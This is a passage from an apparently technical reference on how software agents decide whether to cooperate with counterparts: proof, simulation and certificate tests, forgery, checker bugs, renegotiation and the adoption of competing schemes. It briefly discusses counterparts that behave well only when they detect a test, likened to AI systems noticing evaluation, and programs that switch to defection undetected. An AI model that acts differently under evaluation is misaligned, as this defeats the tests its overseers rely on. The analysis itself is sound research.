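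Counterparts that cooperate whatever the agent does don't count as genuine partners here. Accepting one lowers the agent's payoff from 4 to 3, the same loss as from accepting a defector. If a group is 30% genuine partners, 10% unconditional cooperators and 60% defectors, accepting all of them changes the agent's average payoff by 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.10, even though 40% of the group would cooperate with the agent.

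The threshold applies to the counterparts that a new scheme adds, not to everyone the agent accepts. In the running example, genuine users of certificate scheme A make up 20% of counterparts and forgers 5%. Suppose a second scheme would add genuine users equal to 2% of counterparts and forgers equal to 6%. Two thirds of all certificate holders would still be genuine, but the new scheme would lower the average payoff by 0.02 even if testing itself did not reduce the payoff.

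### Why defectors can't exploit DUPOC

DUPOC never cooperates with a defector as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that every statement it proves is true. The system that Duclaux and colleagues use is sound because its axioms are true of the whole numbers and each proof step leads from true statements to true ones. Clever code can't help a defecting program get around this, because the false statement that it cooperates with DUPOC has no proof of any length.

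The argument holds for every limit on proof length. DUPOC defects against defectors even when the limit is very low, but two DUPOCs cooperate with each other only if it is high enough. A developer who sets the limit too low therefore loses cooperative partners but does not make the agent cooperate with defectors.

An ε-grounded FairBot guarantees its owner less, an average of at least 1 − ε. If the counterpart cooperates with probability q, the FairBot cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and its owner averages 1 − ε + (2 + ε)q, which is lowest when the counterpart always defects. The guarantee holds only if the counterpart acts in the simulation as it would in the real game.

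Even if the axioms are sound, an agent still relies on the software that applies them. Searching for long proofs is infeasible, so a practical agent might ask its counterpart for a proof and only check it. Checking takes much less work, but it requires the agent to process text that a stranger wrote.

Such software can fail, as it has in Lean, the language Duclaux and colleagues used to check their theorems. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid. The bug could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, true or false, if a malicious program ran in the same process. Six days later, Lean fixed another bug that could be exploited even under the recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted authors. On August 21, Lean fixed several more, including one that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's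 internal models.

An agent can require two independently written checkers to agree, which helps unless both accept the same false proof. One of the false proofs behind the August fixes also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug that Lean fixed on July 28, showed that a single proof could exploit separate bugs in Lean's kernel and in nanoda. A developer should therefore treat a proof test's false acceptance rate as very low rather than zero.

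### Acting on a belief about the counterpart

DUPOC's protection also depends on reading the counterpart's actual code. Defectors can exploit the version that has only what Duclaux and colleagues call a belief, a probability for each program it might be facing. This version cooperates if the total probability of the provable cooperators reaches a threshold called the caution parameter.

Suppose the caution is 0.8 and the agent assigns 85% probability to the counterpart being DUPOC and 15% to DefectBot. The agent proves that DUPOC would cooperate, reaches a total of 0.85 and cooperates. If the counterpart is DefectBot, the owner gets 0. Even if the counterpart is DUPOC, it may not cooperate, because the proof assumes it knows for certain whom it faces, and in the game it has only a belief.

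To find out how much information cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues adapted the eight programs from their payoff matrix to receive beliefs about the counterpart's identity. With behavioral signals, these beliefs favor programs that act like the real counterpart, and with syntactic signals they favor programs with similar code. Transparency is the average share of uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that the signal removes, from 0 when it reveals nothing to 1 when it identifies the program. A signal that always narrowed the eight programs to two equally likely ones would have a transparency of 2/3, because narrowing eight programs to one takes three halvings and narrowing them to two takes two.

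They then computed the equilibria at 101 levels of transparency for each level of caution. The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists:

| Caution | Behavioral signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioral signals and caution at 0.8, both programs defect in every equilibrium when transparency is 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at 0.48. Above the threshold, a player who switches to an exploitative program changes the other player's belief enough that the other player defects.

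A DUPOC with caution 1 needs certainty to cooperate. When transparency is less than full, its beliefs in these experiments give some probability to every program, including DefectBot, so it never cooperates. Raising the caution for safety also removes cooperation unless the agent learns more about its counterparts.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs spread. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection.

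These numbers come from a list of eight small programs, so a developer can't apply them to real agents. They also assume, by default, that DUPOC finds no proof in the unsettled pairings. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency. At high caution, it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, so no single transparency threshold separates full cooperation from other outcomes.

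### When a switch leaves no trace

Partial information supports cooperation only if the other player is likely enough to notice a switch to defecting. *Translucent Players* (2016) models this with the probability d that the other player notices the switch and defects too. With the payoffs used here, a player who switches gets 4 if the other doesn't notice and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4 − 3d. Cooperating gives 3, so a player gains nothing by switching when d is at least 1/3.

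The information a program receives about the other can be very crude. In an example from *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), each owner submits only a number, the program's threshold. Each program observes the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the sum is no higher than its own threshold. If both owners choose 1, both programs always cooperate. If one owner lowers their threshold to 0.9, their program defects 20% of the time, which gains them 0.2. But the thresholds are now 0.1 apart, so the other program defects 10% of the time, which loses them 0.3.

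Cooperation fails when both players can switch programs undetected. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other player and takes whichever action they want. They prove that if both players can do this, the pure equilibria between programs have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the plain game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

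Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and one of them cooperates. Its owner could gain 1 by replacing it with a program that looks the same but defects, because the other program would receive the same information and act as before. This contradicts equilibrium. Cooperation fails even if only one player can make such a replacement, because the other would get 0 by cooperating with a defector and can get at least 1 by defecting.

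If an agent sees only how a counterpart acts on a fixed set of test inputs, the counterpart's author can keep that behavior and change how it acts on every other input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters defection only if the counterpart can't tell the real game from a test, and they compare counterparts that can to AI systems that notice when someone is evaluating them.

A program can also pass a test and then defect without its author planning it. TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot because OBot passes its test by cooperating with CooperateBot. But OBot cooperates only with programs that also cooperate with DefectBot. TitForTatBot doesn't, so OBot defects and TitForTatBot's owner gets 0.

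### Forgers choose the weakest test

An error rate describes only the counterparts on which the developer measured it. In the running example, 15% of counterparts are hostile, and only a third of these hold forged A certificates. But whoever wrote the others can read the agent's code, see that it accepts A, and obtain forgeries too. If they all do, A's false acceptance rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and its net value falls from 0.23 to 0.13. A would still be worth supporting, because 20 of every 35 certificate holders would be genuine users.

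Accepting forgeries can also attract more forgers, because a forger gets 4 from the agent instead of 1. If 12 more forgers arrived for every 100 existing counterparts, A's net value would fall to about zero.

An agent that accepts any of several certificates can be fooled by forging the weakest one. Suppose nobody could forge A but every hostile program could forge B. An agent that supported only A would accept no hostile programs, and adding B would let in all 15%. B's net value would then be 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.17, compared with −0.04 in the original example. If every hostile program could already get in with a forged A certificate, adding B would admit no new ones, and B's net value would be −0.02.

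Authors can also test their programs in private. Suppose a recognizer wrongly accepts 1% of the defectors that a developer has collected. If an author runs it on independent variants of a defecting program, each with the same 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. The 1% rate is then a poor estimate of how often the recognizer will accept the defectors that the agent meets.

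The table shows the owner's average loss per hostile counterpart, compared with mutual defection. The last column assumes that every hostile author chooses the program that does the most damage and can obtain any certificate:

| Test | Original example | Hostile authors adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Proof test with a sound checker | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation test with ε = 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Certificate A | 0.33 | 1 |
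| Certificate B | 0.13 | 1 |

For the proof and simulation tests, a mathematical argument covers every possible counterpart, so adapting to the tests doesn't help a counterpart exploit the agent as long as the checker is correct and the simulation is faithful. The security of the certificate tests depends on how hard it is to obtain a forged certificate.

Auditors can make forging less attractive by revoking forged certificates quickly. A defector with a forged certificate earns 4 units per game instead of 1, a gain of 3. If the auditor revokes the certificate after 10 games, forging is worthwhile only if it costs less than 30 units, compared with 3,000 units if the certificate lasts 1,000 games.

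### The testing code as a target

To test a counterpart, an agent has to process input that the counterpart's author controls. An exact-copy test only compares characters, while a certificate test reads a file format and checks a signature, a proof test translates the counterpart's code into mathematical statements, and a simulation test runs that code. More code to handle this input leaves more room for mistakes, and running a counterpart's program generally gives an attacker more opportunities than reading it.

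Security researchers have measured how often such mistakes occur in other software. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's C and C++ code for Android has historically contained about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. These can let an attacker read or overwrite memory that should be off limits. For code in Rust, a language that prevents most of them, the estimate is 0.2 per million lines. It is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, and Google fixed the flaw before release.

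By these figures, a recognizer written in 2,000 lines of C++ would have two such flaws on average, and one of the same length in Rust would have 0.0004. Neither number includes logic errors, such as accepting a certificate with an invalid signature.

*Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites evidence that attackers have exploited fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities. If a 6% rate applied to the C++ recognizer, the chance that attackers would ever exploit any of its flaws would be about 11%. The true chance could be higher for an agent that controls money and shows its code to every counterpart.

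A developer might instead add a scheme by installing someone else's package. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 31,132 "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that extend what an AI agent can do. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% and patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent in 5.2%. The odds of a vulnerability were 2.12 times as high for skills that included executable scripts.

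If recognizer packages had the same rates, independently of one another, an agent with three of them would have a 60% chance of at least one vulnerability and a 15% chance of at least one package with signs of malice. But the scan also counts poor habits as vulnerabilities, such as asking for more permissions than necessary, so many of the vulnerabilities may be of little use to an attacker.

The attack term in the formula is the chance of a break-in times the loss, divided by the number of meetings. Suppose the C++ recognizer handles 10,000 meetings before the developer replaces it, with an 11% chance that one attacker breaks in once during that time. If the break-in loses the owner 100 units, the attack term is 0.11 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.0011 per meeting, far below the 0.10 in the running example. If the agent controls the owner's savings and the break-in loses 10,000 units, the term rises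 to 0.11 per meeting.

Whether scheme B is worth supporting then depends on the size of the potential loss. Without an attack, B gains 0.06 per meeting, or 600 units over 10,000 meetings. If an attack would lose 10,000 units, the developer ends up 600 ahead in 89% of cases and 9,400 behind in the other 11%, an average loss of 500. Most developers who supported B would never see an attack and would record a steady gain.

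A record without break-ins can't settle the question in any reasonable time. To be 95% confident that the chance of a break-in per meeting is below p, a developer needs about 3/p meetings without one. If a break-in loses 10,000 units, B breaks even when p is 6 in a million, so the developer would need about 500,000 meetings without a break-in, 50 times as many as the recognizer will handle. Even then, attackers could later find a new flaw.

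A developer can keep some attackers away from the vulnerable code by using the list of known hostile programs from the last section, which would catch a third of the hostile counterparts before the agent read their certificates. If those counterparts were as likely to attack as the rest, the list would cut A's loss from attacks from 0.10 to about 0.067. That reduction is more than six times what the list saved in inspection. However, an author whose program is on the list can rewrite the program to evade it.

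Reducing the loss is often easier than reducing the chance of a break-in. The developer can run the recognizer in a separate process that has no access to the owner's accounts and can only return "accept" or "reject." An attacker who takes over that process can at worst make the agent cooperate with a defector, unless the isolation also fails. The loss falls from 10,000 units to 1, and B becomes worth supporting again.

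## When does a narrow recognizer do better than a broad one?

Adding a recognizer could still lower the agent's payoff even if inspection used no resources and attacks caused no losses. The formula assumes that the agent keeps all its old partners when its recognized set grows, but counterparts can read the agent's code, and some respond to the change. The agent may also do better by defecting on a counterpart or holding out for a different deal than by cooperating.

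### Partners that reject lenient programs

PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ, so an agent that becomes more lenient can lose PrudentBot as a partner. Suppose a DUPOC agent meets neural networks that would cooperate with it but are too opaque for it to prove that they will. Its developer adds an ε-grounded simulation test, with ε = 0.05, that runs whenever the proof search fails. If these networks make up 5% of counterparts, the test raises the average payoff by 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

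But the agent now cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time. The original PrudentBot, which requires θ = 1, cooperated with the old agent but defects against the new one, so the agent's owner averages 0.95 from each PrudentBot instead of 3. If 5% of counterparts are original PrudentBots, the average loss across all counterparts is 0.1025, slightly more than the gain from the test.

The developer can avoid the loss by replacing the blind cooperation with a time limit. The agent runs the network for up to a second and copies its action, or defects if the time runs out. This agent always defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can accept it.

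Some counterparts have conflicting conditions for cooperating, so an agent has to choose between them. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. The original PrudentBot requires proof that a program defects against DefectBot. TrollBot checks only how an agent treats DefectBot, so an agent that cooperates with DefectBot can defect against TrollBot and get 4 instead of 1, a gain of 3. But it loses 1 to each DefectBot and 2 with each PrudentBot. If 5% of counterparts are DefectBots and 10% are PrudentBots, cooperating with DefectBot is worthwhile only if TrollBots make up more than (0.05 + 2 × 0.10) / 3, or about 8%.

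The example of E and E′ shows that no program does best against every counterpart. Those two programs judge a counterpart by its text, but the same problem arises for programs that judge only behavior. Barasz and colleagues study programs that decide by what they can prove about the counterpart's actions, either toward themselves or toward simpler programs. This kind includes DUPOC and PrudentBot but not the exact-copy program. If two programs of this kind ever act differently against a third, then some program of the same kind cooperates with one of the two and defects against the other. So if a developer widens or narrows such an agent's set, some possible counterpart cooperates with the old version and defects against the new one.

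There is also a limit to how broad a safe agent can be. Barasz and colleagues define a series of FairBot variants in which an agent needs stronger axioms to predict each variant than the one before. They state that any program of the kind they study that defects against DefectBot will not cooperate with any variant beyond some point in the series.

These results cover possible counterparts, but a developer needs to prepare only for likely ones. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot that arose naturally, though they have no formal argument for this. TrollBot's author has little to gain from it, since any agent that cooperates with DefectBot can defect on TrollBot without penalty. PrudentBot's author does have a motive, because the second test earns 1 more from each program that always cooperates. A developer should therefore worry about losing cooperation with PrudentBots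 and can mostly ignore TrollBots.

An agent can sometimes broaden its recognizer without losing any partners. For example, PrudentBot can use much stronger axioms for its DefectBot test, which lets it verify more programs. This doesn't make it less safe, because it still requires a proof that the counterpart cooperates with it.

### Defecting on naive cooperators

An agent gets 4 by defecting on a program that cooperates regardless and 3 by cooperating with it. Barasz and colleagues argue that people defect in such cases without hesitation. In their tongue-in-cheek example, someone with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The virus could "defect" by mutating and putting its host in the hospital, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to repay it by spreading it.

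DUPOC cooperates conditionally and CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, but both provably cooperate with a cooperative agent. An agent that looks only at how its counterpart acts toward it therefore can't tell them apart. Barasz and colleagues prove that any proof-based program limited to this information cooperates with CooperateBot if it provably cooperates with DUPOC. PrudentBot avoids this by also checking how the counterpart treats a third program, DefectBot.

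Filan objected that the relevant question is instead whether the counterpart would still cooperate if this particular agent defected. An agent can test this in a repeated game by defecting once and watching what happens, but not in a one-shot game. Oesterheld suggested that a player who copies the other's last move might try this test around round 20.

The two of them also sketched a more direct test. The agent first looks for a proof of "if this agent defects, the counterpart cooperates," and defects if it finds one. It therefore defects against CooperateBot. Oesterheld suspected that the test would run into a logical problem, and it does. Suppose the axioms proved that the agent cooperates with some counterpart. They would also prove the tested statement, because a conditional whose first half is false is true. The agent would find that proof and defect, so the axioms would have proved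 something false.

Sound axioms therefore never prove that this agent cooperates with anyone. DUPOC, CIMCIC and PrudentBot all defect against it if they use the same axioms and can search for proofs of any length. In the running example these programs make up 35% of counterparts, so the agent would lose at least 0.70 by using the test and gain only 0.01 for each percentage point of naive cooperators.

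Even a reliable test wouldn't remove the risk when experts write the programs, because their other programs may reject an agent that exploits a CooperateBot. Oesterheld worries that one of those other programs may be simulating the agent against CooperateBot, and the agent can't tell this simulation from the real game.

In a tournament he would mostly exploit such programs, because he guesses that about 30% of entries do nothing useful. But only the ones that cooperate are worth exploiting. Three of the 21 entries (14%) in Mennen's tournament always cooperated, so an agent gains 0.14 on average by defecting on them. It loses 2 for each partner it drives away, so the gain disappears if more than 7% of counterparts stop cooperating in response. In general, defecting on naive cooperators is worthwhile when they are more than twice as common as the partners the agent loses as a result.

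### Longer programs are harder to reason about

A broad agent usually has more code, and a proof-based counterpart has to reason about that code before it cooperates. When Filan and Oesterheld discussed an agent that first checks whether the counterpart's author was thinking strategically, Filan said that the more complicated a program is, the harder it is for others to prove things about it. Oesterheld added that two proof-based programs with such a check would also need to prove that they assess the situation in the same way.

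How much a test requires a counterpart to prove depends on what the agent does when the test triggers. Suppose an agent runs a certificate test and then a proof test, and cooperates if the counterpart passes either one. A DUPOC that meets this agent has to prove only that the certificate test finishes, not what its result is, because the agent cooperates if the DUPOC passes and moves on to the proof test if it fails.

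An extra test that makes the agent defect, such as a check for naive cooperators, is harder for a DUPOC to handle than one that makes it cooperate, because the DUPOC has to prove that the test won't trigger. If the test searches for a proof, the DUPOC has to show that this search fails, which can take stronger axioms or a much longer proof.

PrudentBot has the opposite difficulty because it also has to prove that the agent defects against DefectBot. To do this, it has to show that DefectBot fails every test that could lead the agent to cooperate. Each scheme a developer adds makes this proof longer, and a PrudentBot with a tight limit on proof length may fail to find a proof and defect.

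Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a partial answer using the allowance for longer code mentioned earlier. Let k be a program's basic limit on proof length, let ℓ be the length of the counterpart's code, and let G(ℓ) be the allowance, which grows with ℓ. A program is "G-fair" if it cooperates whenever the counterpart's cooperation can be proved in at most k + G(ℓ) characters. Critch proves that two G-fair programs cooperate if both of their basic limits are above some threshold and G grows fast enough. With an efficient proof system, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough, so doubling the length of the counterpart's code quadruples the allowance.

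This doesn't fully protect a broad agent. The threshold may differ between pairs of programs, and Critch doesn't calculate it, so a longer agent may need counterparts with higher basic limits. The allowance is also part of the counterpart's code, so the agent's developer can't add it. If a group of counterparts has fixed limits that are just high enough for a short agent, a developer who makes the agent too long for them loses 2 times the group's share.

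Simulation-based counterparts don't have this problem, since they run the agent instead of reasoning about it. Longer code matters to them only if it takes longer to run. Filan thought this might be an advantage of simulation.

### When a poorer deal displaces a better one

So far, cooperation has meant one thing, 3 for each side. When there are several ways to cooperate, an agent that accepts a new one may end up with it in place of a better one. The meeting game of DiGiovanni and colleagues shows how. Call the owner who prefers slot 1 Ana and the owner who prefers slot 2 Ben:

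| The assistants agree on | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each assistant has a list of slots it accepts, and if both lists contain slots 1 and 2, the assistants flip a coin between them. Ana expects 60% of the assistants she might meet to be flexible, accepting slot 1 or slot 2, and 40% to be stubborn, accepting only slot 2. The table shows her payoffs:

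| Ana's assistant accepts | Against a flexible assistant | Against a stubborn assistant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 only | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Slots 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Slot 1, and slot 2 only if the other assistant rejects slot 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |

Adding slot 2 to a fixed list gains Ana 1 against stubborn assistants and loses her 1 against flexible ones, so the narrow list is better when flexible assistants are more common.

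*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov et al., 2021) reports a similar trade-off in agents that were trained separately and then paired. In one of its repeated games, two players could coordinate on an outcome that gave them 4 and 1, which has the higher total, or on one that gave them 2 each, which is more equal. Agents with different ideas of fairness often failed to coordinate. When each agent had a set of fairness rules to choose from, coordination failed only if the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepted several rules ended up following the rule of a counterpart that accepted only one, so a player who could have had 4 gets 2 against a counterpart that accepts only the equal outcome.

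In the last row of Ana's table, her assistant gives way only when it has to, which avoids the trade-off only if counterparts don't adapt to it. Ben can read the assistant's code, so he can see that he gets 1 if his own assistant is flexible and 3 if he removes slot 1 from its list. Ana's conditional offer gives every flexible counterpart a reason to become stubborn, and if they all do, her average falls to 1.

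Slot 3 gives Ben no such reason, because it is worth 1 to him, the same as slot 1. Accepting slot 3 also looks harmless for Ana, because if both lists contain slot 1 as well, no sensible rule would pick slot 3, which is worse for her and no better for him.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that adding slot 3 to a fixed list can still hurt, because the assistants can also agree on lotteries. Suppose Ben's assistant accepts slot 3 and a coin flip between slot 1 and no meeting. The coin flip is worth 1.5 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben. If Ana's assistant accepts the coin flip but not slot 3, she gets 1.5. If it accepts both, neither deal is better for both owners, so the rule for choosing may pick slot 3, in which case she gets 1. But if Ben's assistant accepts only slot 3, adding slot 3 to her assistant's list raises Ana's payoff from 0 to 1. Ana wants her assistant to accept slot 3 when Ben's accepts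 nothing else and reject it when Ben's also accepts the coin flip, which a fixed list can't do.

### Accepting more without expecting to lose

DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by extending their renegotiation programs, in a design that they call conditional set-valued renegotiation. Besides its default plan, each program has a rule for which deals it will accept instead, and the rule can depend on the counterpart's rule:

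```
if counterpart is also a program of this design:
    outcome = result of the two default plans
    own_set = deals this program accepts in place of outcome,
              given the counterpart's rule
    other_set = deals the counterpart accepts in place of outcome,
                given this program's rule
    if own_set and other_set overlap:
        outcome = shared_choice(overlap)
    play this program's part of outcome
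else:
    follow the default plan
```

Every deal in either set has to be at least as good for both owners as the default outcome. `shared_choice` picks a deal from the overlap such that no other deal there is better for both owners. Both programs need the same function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing it is more like agreeing on a programming language than like another bargaining problem, because an owner can get the same results under any such function by changing which deals their program accepts.

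Their main result, Theorem 3, concerns each owner's floor, the lowest payoff the owner gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is better for one owner without being worse for the other. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them, so the floor is 1 for both owners.

The theorem describes an extension that an owner can add to any program. Each owner has a minimum, which is the higher of their floor and the payoff they would otherwise get. The extension accepts deals that give its own owner at least their minimum and the other owner exactly theirs. If Ana and Ben would otherwise clash and get 0, Ana's extension adds the deals worth 1 to Ben and between 1 and 3 to her, which are slot 1, slot 3 and the lotteries between them. Ben's extension adds slot 2, slot 3 and the lotteries between those. Only slot 3 is in both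 sets, so both owners get 1.

Against the assistant that also accepts the coin flip, Ana would get 1.5 without the extension. The extension then adds only deals worth at least 1.5 to her, so it excludes slot 3 and she still gets 1.5.

The proof compares the old and extended programs against one counterpart at a time. If the counterpart accepts none of the added deals, nothing changes. If it accepts some, all of them are at least as good for both owners as the old outcome, and the theorem assumes that adding such deals never makes `shared_choice` pick something worse. The extended program therefore does at least as well against every counterpart the owner considers possible, however likely each one is. When both owners use extended programs, each gets at least their floor.

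The extension stops at the floor because of the problem with slot 2. If Ana's program accepted deals that were better for Ben, he would have a reason to withdraw the deals that are best for her. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that, under some beliefs, the owners improve their deal in every round of renegotiation and still end up barely above the floor. In the meeting game that is about 1 each, while a coin flip between slots 1 and 2 would average 2 each.

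### When the guarantee fails for cooperation schemes

The theorem requires the owner to be certain that counterparts which don't renegotiate will treat the program exactly as they would treat its default plan alone. The owner must also be certain that counterparts which do renegotiate won't withdraw any deals because of the extension, though they may add deals that the extension contains.

Adding a renegotiation step can lose a program its counterpart's cooperation, even if DiGiovanni and colleagues are right that it is implausible anyone would punish a program merely for being willing to renegotiate. Suppose the default plan is the exact-copy program E. E cooperates with E, but it defects against E with a renegotiation step because the text is different. The modified program still follows its default plan and cooperates with E, so its owner gets 0 instead of 3. If 10% of counterparts are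 E, adding the step loses the owner 0.30 on average. A proof-based counterpart may also stop cooperating if the additional code makes its proof too long.

A scheme can also be designed to penalize agents that recognize other schemes. In the running example, an agent that uses the proof test and certificate scheme A averages 2.23, and adding scheme B lowers this to 2.19. If A's auditor revokes the certificate of any agent that also accepts B, an agent that adds B loses its partners in A, and the best average it can get is 1.96.

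Even when both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees nothing useful in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting on a cooperator is efficient, because no other outcome gives the defector as much. The cooperator gets 0, so the floor is 0, but each owner can already get at least 1 by defecting. If two programs would defect on each other, the two extensions have only one outcome in common, which is 1 for each. The programs can reach 3 each if both also accept mutual cooperation, but the theorem gives neither owner a reason to accept it. The theorem therefore supports breadth for schemes that divide the gains differently, as in the meeting game.

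The theorem also shows only that the owner doesn't expect to lose by using the extension. An owner who thinks no counterpart will accept the added deals expects to gain nothing, so even a small inspection cost is a reason to leave the extension out. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that owners accept more deals when doing so leaves their expected payoff unchanged, but acknowledge that an owner could just as safely add only their own favorite deal. If Ana added only slot 1 and Ben only slot 2, they would still get 0.

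The table lists the conditions that favor each kind of set:

| | A narrow set does better when | A broad set does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new test | It exceeds twice the share of new partners, after subtracting false acceptance | It is below that |
| How counterparts judge the agent | Many compare its text or check how it treats DefectBot | Most check only how it acts toward them |
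| Naive cooperators | They are more than twice as common as the partners the agent loses by exploiting them | They are rarer, or experts wrote them |
| Counterparts' proof searches | The limits are fixed and barely high enough for a short agent | The limits grow with the agent's code, or counterparts simulate |
| Counterparts' flexibility, when there are several deals and the agent's list is fixed | Most also accept the agent's favorite deal | Most insist on their own favorite |
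| What the new deal gives the counterpart | More than the deals it already accepts, so it has a reason to withdraw those | No more than it would get anyway or its floor, whichever is higher |
| Whether acceptance can depend on the counterpart | It can't, so a poorer deal may displace a better one | It can, and nobody punishes the agent for it |

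## How does one developer's choice change what others build?

The calculations so far used a fixed mix of counterparts. But other developers make the same calculations, and their priors depend partly on which agents are already in use. When one developer supports a scheme, it changes which schemes are worth supporting for the others.

### Two schemes and three choices

The following small model is original to this reference. Suppose two certificate schemes, A and B, work equally well, and each developer supports A only, B only, or both. Two agents cooperate if they share a scheme, and each owner then gets 3 instead of 1. Supporting a second scheme lowers an agent's payoff by c = 0.14 per meeting, which was the total cost of scheme B in the running example. Let a be the share of agents that support only A and b the share that support only B. The average payoffs are then:

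```
A only:  3 − 2b
B only:  3 − 2a
Both:    3 − c = 2.86
```

An agent with only A fails to cooperate only with the B-only agents. Adding B is therefore worthwhile when 2b is greater than 0.14, or b is above 7%, the same break-even share as before. In general, the threshold is c/g, where g is the gain from cooperation, here 2. The table shows the payoffs for several mixes:

| A only | B only | Both | Payoff, A only | Payoff, B only | Payoff, both |
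|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.86 |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.60 | 2.40 | 2.86 |
| 7% | 7% | 86% | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 8% | 6% | 86% | 2.88 | 2.84 | 2.86 |
| 40% | 3% | 57% | 2.94 | 2.20 | 2.86 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

When half the agents support only one scheme and half support only the other, supporting both is clearly best, so more developers do it. But this leaves fewer agents with only one scheme, and those agents are the only reason to support both. When 7% of agents support only the first scheme, 7% only the second and 86% both, all three choices earn the same, so no developer gains by switching.

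This balance is unstable. If A gets slightly ahead, as in the fourth row, A-only agents earn the most and B-only agents the least. Suppose that choices with above-average payoffs become more common, as in the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory. A-only agents always earn 2(a − b) more than B-only agents, so any lead grows. Once B-only agents fall below 7%, agents with both schemes can save 0.14 by dropping B, and eventually everyone supports only A. The scheme that starts with more exclusive supporters always takes over.

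A single large developer can therefore decide the outcome. Suppose a company runs 2% of all agents in the balanced mix and removes B from them. The mix becomes 9% A-only agents, 7% B-only agents and 84% that recognize both. B-only agents then earn 2.82 while the other two kinds earn 2.86, so B-only agents become rarer, which makes B less useful to everyone else.

### Who benefits from a second scheme

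A developer who adds a scheme also helps the counterparts that use it. Suppose 5% of agents support only B. A developer with an A-only agent would gain 0.10 per meeting by adding B but lose 0.14 from supporting it, so they leave it out. But the owners of the B-only agents would together gain another 0.10 per meeting. Counting both sides, B is worth adding when more than 3.5% of agents support only B, but the developer comes out ahead only when more than 7% do.

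The B users can close this gap by doing some of the work themselves, for example by writing a recognizer for B, having security experts check it and giving it away. If this lowers the cost of supporting B from 0.14 to 0.08, the threshold falls to 4%, and the developer adds B.

### When compatibility delays agreement

Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four ways products become compatible. Users can adopt a technology independently, companies can negotiate in a standards organization, everyone can follow a leader, or users can rely on converters or use several technologies at once. Agents that support both schemes take the fourth approach.

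Converters make one technology partly compatible with another. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, Farrell and Saloner (1992) found that markets without converters often reach inefficient outcomes, but that converters can make matters worse.

The two-scheme model suggests that developers who support both schemes can reduce other developers' reason to switch. If 60% of agents support only A and 40% support only B, the A-only agents earn 0.40 more, which gives B's users a strong reason to switch. If half of each group adds the other scheme, 30% support only A, 20% support only B and 50% support both, and the difference falls to 0.20. When those shares are 7.5%, 6.5% and 86%, the difference is 0.02. Nearly all agents can then cooperate with each other, so few developers have much reason to settle on one scheme.

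Whether this is harmful depends on how long the split lasts. In the 60/40 split without dual support, the average payoff is 2.04, which is 0.96 less than if everyone used the same scheme. With widespread dual support, the shortfall is 0.14. If those averages held throughout, dual support would be worse overall only if it made the split last more than about seven times as long.

Farrell and Saloner also found that a technology's only supplier may have an incentive to make conversion costly. Suppose A's auditor can raise the cost of supporting both schemes in the 60/40 split, perhaps by charging extra for certificates on agents that also accept B. At a cost of 0.14, both groups gain by adding the other scheme. At 0.90, an A-only agent earns 2.20, a B-only agent 1.80 and an agent with both 2.10, so only B's users gain by adding the other scheme. As the B-only agents disappear, the agents with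 both schemes drop B. Any cost between 0.80 and 1.20 has this effect, so the auditor of the larger scheme can use a high cost to remove the smaller one.

Agreement is harder if the schemes divide the gains differently, as in the meeting game, where each owner preferred a different slot. *Competing Conventions with Costly Information Acquisition* (2021) models two groups that prefer different conventions. Players can give up some of their payoff to learn which group their opponent belongs to, and then choose accordingly. The long-run outcome depends on the size of the groups, how strongly they prefer their own convention and how much payoff players must give up for the information.

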